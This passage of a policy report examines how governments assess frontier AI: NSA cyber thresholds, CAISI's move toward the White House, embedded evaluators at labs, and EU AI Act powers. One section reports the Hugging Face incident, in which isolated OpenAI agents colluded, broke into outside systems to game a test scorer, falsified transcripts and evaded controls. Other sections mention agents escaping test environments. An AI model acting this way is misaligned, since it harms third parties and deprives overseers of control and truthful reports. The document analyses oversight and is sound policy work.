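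The order expressly rules out using Section 3 to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models, and the maker of a model that crosses the threshold can refuse to show it to anyone. The labs may still feel some pressure to cooperate, because the administration blocked two of Anthropic's models the same summer.

Section 3 also covers only cyber capability, so the NSA's test need not cover whether a model could help someone make a biological virus or would resist its makers' attempts to correct it. The case for security agencies is strongest for hacking, so success there would not show that they should judge everything else.

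### The framework and the labs that take part

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the voluntary framework, and they seem to have met the deadline. At the beginning of August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The administration has kept the test and the thresholds secret, as the order allows. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House did not publish it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, and no public version appears to have been released since.

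OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin, and a staff-level meeting was due on 4 August. Reviewing the draft did not amount to handing over a model, and neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who takes part or what the model reviews found. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not name the participants, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The headline suggests that the agency wants access to far more than the few models that might cross the threshold.

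OpenAI is the only lab that has clearly and publicly confirmed taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the start of September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the review "productive". Politico reported that the White House had asked labs to keep new models from UK AISI until the American reviews were over, which suggests that other companies were also taking part. Google and Anthropic are the most likely, given their role in the draft.

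Altman described the review as work with the "safety institutes" of the United States and Britain, which is consistent with a later report that CAISI has a role in the framework. The NSA seems to depend on CAISI, a civilian centre, for at least some of the testing. If so, the arrangement may be more of a partnership than the order's text suggests. How much each agency contributes is not known outside the government.

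### CAISI and the White House

Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters was relaying a report by The Information, a news website. A Commerce official was the source for the invitation, and a White House official was the source for the planned transfer. Three senior people would be a serious loss for a centre whose budget pays for fewer than 30, unless they continued to direct its work from the White House.

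By early November the change looked less formal. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still formally belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department, and it is unclear whether the three officials have moved.

A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the White House's decisions on AI because of coordination problems with Commerce. This argument has some merit, since CAISI's findings apparently counted for little when the administration blocked Anthropic's models. The officials whom the NSA's director must consult about the threshold under Executive Order 14409 include Kratsios and Cairncross but not the director of NIST, so the centre's staff may also have more influence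 on that decision through the two White House officials than through their own department. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

A White House office has little protection from a change of president or a quarrel among advisers, and its staff may find it harder to give their superiors unwelcome news. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. The centre had already stopped publishing its assessments when these reports appeared.

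Agencies can also coordinate without moving staff between them. In October 2026, CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, worked with CISA and the NSA's security centre to write and publish ten voluntary practices for labs to deal with AI agents that get round their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, making sure an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. CAISSI contributed its experience of testing frontier models, and outside members of a NIST consortium commented on the document.

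The new name doesn't seem to have changed who reports to whom. The NSA's AI Security Center also changed its name, to the Super Intelligence Security Center. The September order behind these changes gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. He announced it days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a leading role, according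 to *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of the Associated Press's reporting.

Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, so he can ask for secret information about foreign AI projects and take it straight to the president. The force's members are also senior enough to get a company's chief executive to a meeting. The force does less to address the shortage of technical knowledge. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the other known members are politicians and senior officials. They will need someone to tell them whether a lab's explanation makes sense, and CAISSI's researchers are the obvious people to ask. Trump said the force would also seek the views of consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and the AI companies, according to Associated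 Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members will learn what these groups want from AI policy, but much less about what a model can do.

So far, the administration's AI task force seems to have worked largely on holding companies to their promises. On 3 December, its members met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date.

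These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in November, when the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The government can see on 1 January whether each lab has an auditor, but it would need technical staff to judge whether the auditor was any good.

### Tests that outsiders can't check

The main objection to the executive order is its secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no qualified outsider able to catch mistakes. If the test is too easy, harmless models will take up the agency's time. If it is too hard or measures the wrong skills, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the public would have no way of knowing. The federation wants research centres that already work for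 the Defense Department to check the standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision.

Publishing a test of hacking ability would create problems too. As with any published benchmark, the questions could end up in a model's training data. A lab that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. A good NSA test would probably also draw on techniques that the agency has seen in real attacks or uses itself, so publishing it could teach attackers those techniques and reveal what the agency knows. These are good reasons to keep the questions from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from a cleared outside reviewer, who could look for errors without publishing anything.

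The history of cryptography has examples that support both sides. In the 1970s, the NSA helped design a cipher that NIST's predecessor adopted as the national standard. Neither the agency nor IBM, which developed the cipher, would fully explain the design, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics published a powerful method of attacking ciphers and found that this one resisted it unusually well, because its designers had known about the method since the 1970s and had strengthened the cipher against it.

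In 2006, NIST published a standard that included a random number generator from the NSA. Outside researchers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST later withdrew the generator. For years, people relying on these standards had no good way to tell whether the secrecy behind them was honest. The covered frontier model threshold puts the labs and the public in a similar position, even if the NSA's director sets it carefully and in good faith.

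The rest of the process is hidden too, and security needs do not explain why. The federation points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A company with early access to a strong model can repair its systems before its competitors can, so the choice has commercial as well as security consequences. The federation proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hacker would learn very little from those criteria or from the voluntary framework, which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release. The group told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

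Collecting so much secret material in one place also makes it worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service warns that the model details and threat data held in federal systems could become a target. The NSA is better protected than most agencies, but in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools. Within weeks, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England.

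### Security expertise inside the British institute

Britain put intelligence officers and AI researchers together from the beginning, but in a civilian body. The head of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, joined the original taskforce's advisory board in 2023, alongside academic researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The institute employs people from the intelligence agencies, including its interim director. It also works with GCHQ, universities and the National Cyber Security Centre, the arm of GCHQ that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks, through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in 2024.

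The institute can therefore use some of what the agencies know and still hire foreigners for many of its technical jobs. It can also publish its findings, as it did for Mythos. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests, but they can compare the results with what labs and other researchers report and ask about any discrepancies. The NSA has published nothing comparable from its reviews.

UK AISI has also moved closer to the centre of government, from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office. The British government announced the transfer of the whole institute, while the American officials' new duties became public through anonymous sources. Britain's prime minister has since used the institute's warnings in Parliament, so a civilian body can evidently get the attention of a country's leader without handing its judgements to an intelligence agency.

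Ties with the intelligence agencies did not protect the institute's access to American models. GCHQ and the NSA have shared intelligence since the 1940s, yet in September 2026 the White House asked labs to keep new models from the institute. Britain also has no equivalent of the covered frontier model, so an alarming result from the institute does not automatically trigger any action.

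## The case for borrowing experts from outside government

Supporters of a public institute and of the security agencies both want AI specialists on the government's permanent staff. Others would keep that staff small and borrow most experts from labs, universities and non-profits. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, made a detailed version of this argument in its November 2025 paper *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Surge capacity is a pool of experts whom a government clears and contracts in advance so that it can call them in during a crisis.

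CAISI and other federal bodies have some technical experts, but their teams are small and overstretched, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. People at the labs also stay up to date because they work on the newest models every day. The federal government could not afford to hire hundreds of such specialists at competitive salaries, and federal pay ceilings would probably rule it out anyway.

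The government would also need different people in different crises. An attacker might trigger a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs a power grid, an agent might escape its controls and spread across networks, or a military system might wrongly classify a harmless event as an attack. The institute sorts the skills for such emergencies into eight groups, from testing models to tracing corrupted data. Keeping enough permanent staff in all eight between emergencies would be expensive.

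The point about changing needs is more convincing than the point about cost. UK AISI has recruited well without matching lab salaries, and governments need evaluators all year because labs keep releasing models. But no government can predict which specialists its next emergency will require. The institute accepts that permanent staff matter and presents surge capacity as an addition to them.

### Preparing before a crisis

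US agencies already have several ways to bring in outsiders for a short time, but each has limits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow someone from a university or non-profit and share the cost with that employer. It excludes for-profit companies, so an agency can't use it to borrow a researcher from a private AI lab. An agency can appoint that researcher as an expert or consultant, but the researcher isn't allowed to do work that regular employees do. A third route, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost, so the researcher would probably take a large pay cut. Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months to bring someone in.

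Security clearance can take longer. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Like NSA jobs, these clearances are open only to US citizens, and past drug use may disqualify some candidates or discourage them from applying.

Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle, because many lab employees own shares or options in their company. Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to lead the British effort for several years, but an engineer has much less reason to sell for six weeks of government work. The labs may also refuse to lend people during a crisis, when they need their own staff most.

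The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together in regular exercises, and leave them in their normal jobs until it needed them. Once called up, they would serve as special government employees, who by law work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. They would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute suggests housing the corps in the White House, NIST, the Department of Energy, or the Department of Homeland Security.

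Agencies could also sign contracts before a crisis. A contract with several firms can leave the amount of work open, so the agency can order specific tasks quickly once a crisis starts. An agency could also keep individual experts on retainer, or add crisis clauses to contracts it already has. New contracts take a long time to set up, so an agency has to start early. The institute also recommends a special hiring authority for AI security experts, more use of temporary clearances, and an understanding that agencies will accept one another's clearances.

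A reserve would reduce the delay but leave much of the conflict of interest. Special government employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. An OpenAI engineer with OpenAI shares could probably help respond to an attack that used a foreign model, but could not easily help with an accident at OpenAI, where their knowledge would be most useful. The reserve would therefore need many members from outside the labs, even though lab employees have the most current knowledge.

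The United States has taken smaller steps. In December 2025, NIST invited AI experts to work with CAISI as federal employees, as guest researchers or through non-profits (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The centre wanted software engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts and structural biologists, among others. It has an office in San Francisco, so researchers there could work with it without moving to Washington.

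### Advisers, contractors and research centres

Secondments bring in people with recent experience for a limited period, and UK AISI takes some. Advisory panels take much less of an expert's time, so they can attract people who would never leave a university post. Britain commissioned the first International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed. They mostly reviewed published research, so ministers can learn from the report how the field is developing, but little about a model that a lab has not released.

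Contractors can supply a finished test or tool. Scale AI's work on DualChem, for instance, gave CAISI a chemistry test that the centre did not have to build alone. But a contractor may also sell to the labs, or hope to, so some reformers prefer non-profits that work only for the government.

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a non-profit research body that works for government sponsors under long contracts. FFRDCs don't have to follow civil service pay scales, and many of their staff already hold clearances. The Federation of American Scientists wants such centres to check the NSA's secret standards. It named four in its October 2026 proposal: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

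These centres already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cyber security. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the labs. The federation models its plan on FedRAMP, the federal programme in which independent assessors test cloud services and government officials decide whether to authorise them. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the Defense Department already has contracts with all four centres.

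Of the four, the Center for Communications and Computing is a poor choice for this job because the NSA sponsors it, so it would be checking its main client's standards. The other three have more distance from the NSA because other parts of the Defense Department sponsor them. They would still be safer judges of a lab's claims than of a test their sponsors had built.

### Third-party and embedded evaluators

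A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests models and is independent of both the lab and the government. Labs usually invite these evaluators and agree the terms with them. A government can read the published results without paying for the work, but it doesn't choose the questions.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. The longest continuous access any of them had to GPT-5 before its August 2025 release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Technical access was better, since at least one evaluator could use a version without filters or the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

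METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has also assessed whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets could appear in the public version.

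Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with continuing access to its models, records and staff. It argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release. These risks may also depend on how well the lab monitors its models, which nobody can find out by testing the finished product.

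In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Researchers soon proposed detailed standards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These assessments would cover how a lab monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the lab. Apollo warned that the scheme might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the lab's decisions.

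### How far the labs have kept their promises

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the assessment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says evaluators will be able to observe training and speak to staff, which is close to what it promised. But it will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. It acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding were not yet settled.

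Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* on 22 September that OpenAI had named four priority areas for outside assessors and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors published them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
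|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the access agreed |
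| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

Assessors have considerable access by earlier standards. They may see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on their subject. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

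Transluce's access is still less than Altman promised. The non-profit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although internal use is one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators.

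Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may speak freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that nobody in the programme can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

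METR's work would also be less extensive than it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's account supports the general criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. By early December, OpenAI had begun to carry out a weaker version of its promise, and Anthropic had chosen an evaluator with which it had close business ties.

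Governments have only a small part in these arrangements. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while officials, like everyone else, may have to rely on the redacted report. However, OpenAI also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

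### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with three outside researchers to let them investigate. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. No government was a party to the agreement. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

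OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices that was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this evidence, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They could read the raw chains of thought and more than 70,000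 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages that the agents had inserted as experiments. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-launch product testing would not have covered most of them.

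The investigators could not run that research model, because OpenAI had shut it down after the attack. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely partly on OpenAI's account of how the company had collected it. This access fell short of METR's own standard for a thorough inquiry. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

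The agreement also left out several questions a government would want answered. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had developed in training, how far the security breach had spread, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. Agents continued to compromise parts of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, but this was also outside the agreed scope.

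Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a lot of data out of an early draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

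OpenAI could remove unpublished information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future. A reader of the version on the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

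The speed of the inquiry supports the case for borrowing experts. The outsiders were at OpenAI's offices on the day of the agreement, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If a US agency had started hiring them that day through the faster federal routes, they would probably have started work between late October and late January. But they could begin so quickly because OpenAI wanted them there. An agency with its own experts on call would still have needed the company's permission.

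### Team B

Giving outsiders good access is not enough if the people who choose them want a particular answer. In the 1970s, critics of American policy towards the Soviet Union argued that the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. A board of presidential advisers proposed that outsiders check the agency's work, and the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three panels, known as Team B, received the same intelligence as the agency's analysts. One panel studied missile accuracy and another studied air defence. The third and most controversial, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategy and intentions.

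Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. It accused CIA analysts of paying too much attention to weapons and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

Later evidence contradicted much of the panel's report. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it had. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway. In 1989, the CIA reviewed its own forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had repeatedly overestimated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would improve. The estimates that Pipes's panel considered too mild had therefore tended to be too high. The panel had better grounds for warning analysts not to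 assume that Soviet military doctrine matched their own.

The panel's members knew a great deal about the Soviet Union and its armed forces, but the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did, as the panel's own report acknowledged. The Senate intelligence committee later criticised the narrow range of opinion on the panel. A panel with different members could have given the government quite different advice based on the same evidence.

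An official who wants to block or approve an AI model could choose outsiders in the same way and present their report as independent. A better panel would include people who have publicly disagreed about how dangerous such models are, and would publish its disagreements as far as secrecy allowed. AI experts can often settle a dispute about what a model can do by running another test, whereas Team B had no way to test Soviet intentions. Testing helps much less in disputes about models that don't exist yet.

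### Borrowing from other governments

Countries without a leading lab can borrow expertise from governments that already have access to one. On 25 May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed that their AI institutes would share information on model capabilities, exchange research and work together on testing methods. The agreement also allows staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia gains the experience of a larger institute that has tested many models before release. Australia also has a direct interest, since the incidents the labs admitted to after the Hugging Face attack included an AI agent's breach of an Australian government website, ITPro reported.

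The announcement does not promise Australia access to unreleased models. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States went further, covering joint tests, transfers of experts and shared access to models, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The difference matters because British officials may not be free to pass on what a lab has told them in confidence.

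Countries can also share work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with ten founding members including Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. Members develop testing methods together and have tested models in several languages. A small institute can help with this work because its staff may notice that a safeguard works in English but fails in Swahili.

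A government can lose borrowed access for reasons it doesn't control. When the White House asked labs to withhold new models from UK AISI in September 2026, any government that relied on British findings risked losing them too. Shared methods are more durable, since Australian staff who learn to run a good evaluation can still use it on any model they can get.

### Choosing experts and judging their work

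A government that borrows most of its expertise still needs some of its own. The Institute for Law & AI warns that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess AI specialists quickly. Agencies could also compete for the same few people during a crisis. The institute wants Congress to pay for recruiters who understand the field and build relationships with experts before the government needs them.

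Officials also need to know enough to write the questions. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI and the investigators decided together what to leave out. A government that commissioned a similar inquiry would have to know that investigators need access to training data to explain how training produced the agents' behaviour, but not to establish what the agents did. If officials left that access out of the contract, even excellent investigators could not answer the question about training.

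They would then have to judge the answers. OpenAI selected the first 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the attack, so that set could not show how common such behaviour was among all the agents in the test. The outside investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and they obtained a broader set. An official without technical training might have read a report based on the first set and seen no reason to ask how it was chosen.

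## The case for legal powers to inspect and test

Hiring or borrowing good evaluators does not get them access to a model. In Britain and the United States, the labs decide whether to grant it. The limits that UK AISI, the Hugging Face investigators and Transluce ran into in the second half of 2026 had nothing to do with the quality of their researchers.

Supporters of legal powers want officials to be able to demand information and test a model whether or not its maker agrees. Such powers would also cover companies that never volunteer, which may be the ones a government most needs to examine. A lab that leaves an embarrassing result out of a voluntary briefing risks little more than its reputation, so a legal duty to answer truthfully, backed by fines, would give it a stronger reason to disclose the result.

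Defenders of voluntary access reply that labs share more, and sooner, when they have less to fear. An engineer may tell a UK AISI researcher about a safeguard that failed, but would probably talk to a lawyer first if the conversation could lead to a fine. Compulsion can also encourage a company to do only what the law requires. If the rules specify access through an interface, for example, the lab has little reason to offer a version of the model without safeguards. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos quickly even though it had no power to demand the model, which supports this argument.

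Voluntary access was also faster after the Hugging Face attack. Outside researchers were in OpenAI's offices 16 days after the attack ended, while the European Commission, which has legal powers, took 116 days to send OpenAI specific questions about such incidents. But OpenAI invited the researchers after a very public failure, and on terms it had agreed to. A lab would have less reason to invite anyone after a worse incident that nobody else had noticed.

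Governments can combine voluntary disclosure with legal powers. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, and they usually avoid a penalty if they do. The aviation regulator keeps its powers to inspect airlines and ground aircraft. Pilots have reason to be frank with NASA because it can't punish them. The EU AI Office has a harder task because it wants frank conversations with the same companies it may later fine.

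### How the EU's powers work

The EU AI Act sets duties for every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

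The AI Office can start by requesting information under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documents the Act obliges a company to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, list what it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

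If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, even if the company's documentation is adequate. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

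Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which programs use to query a model, and through other technical means, including source code. It does not mention weights, and source code without them reveals little about what a trained model can do. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's draft of a more detailed regulation filled this gap by listing weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* noted that the draft also set criteria for the independence of outside experts.

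CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) set out the significant changes the technology industry wanted. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. It covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

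Independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 experts for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an alert must describe the facts, give reasons and have the support of at least a simple majority. The AI Office may then use its powers but doesn't have to.

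Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million, or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year if that turnover was above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model is safe. The company can respond to the preliminary findings and later appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. In serious cases, the AI Office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm WSGR. Losing European customers could cost a lab more than the fine.

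These powers have important gaps. None of these articles expressly allows officials to enter a lab's offices or interview its staff, as EU competition inspectors can. Companies also generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The more serious gap concerns unreleased models. The Act generally exempts testing before release, which left it unclear how the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face attack, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU's powers are therefore weakest over the models that outsiders know least about, such as the unreleased research model behind most of that attack. However, companies that signed the Code of Practice promised to manage risks throughout a model's development, which gives the AI Office some basis for asking about the stages before release.

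### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

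The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking how they secured their models, used outside experts to test them, and monitored them after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second group is a good argument for legal powers, since an informal approach had failed with these companies.

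The AI Office called the letters a "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 101, which applies to model providers, has no exception for ignoring simple requests, so a provider that ignored the letters would risk a fine.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It had learned of some from the press. According to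 Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Fining a company can't make it hand over information it doesn't have, so inspectors would need to search its logs themselves or make it improve its monitoring, and both require technical judgement.

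By late November the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine for a model provider. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of the Act in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. They want evaluations to follow the information requests, along with fines and market removal if necessary. They also argued that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those claims.

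Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator. The AI Office has also said it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" to formal powers as a first step, according to WSGR. Its officials seem to accept part of the case for voluntary cooperation, though a company may take these dialogues more seriously when the regulator can fine it.

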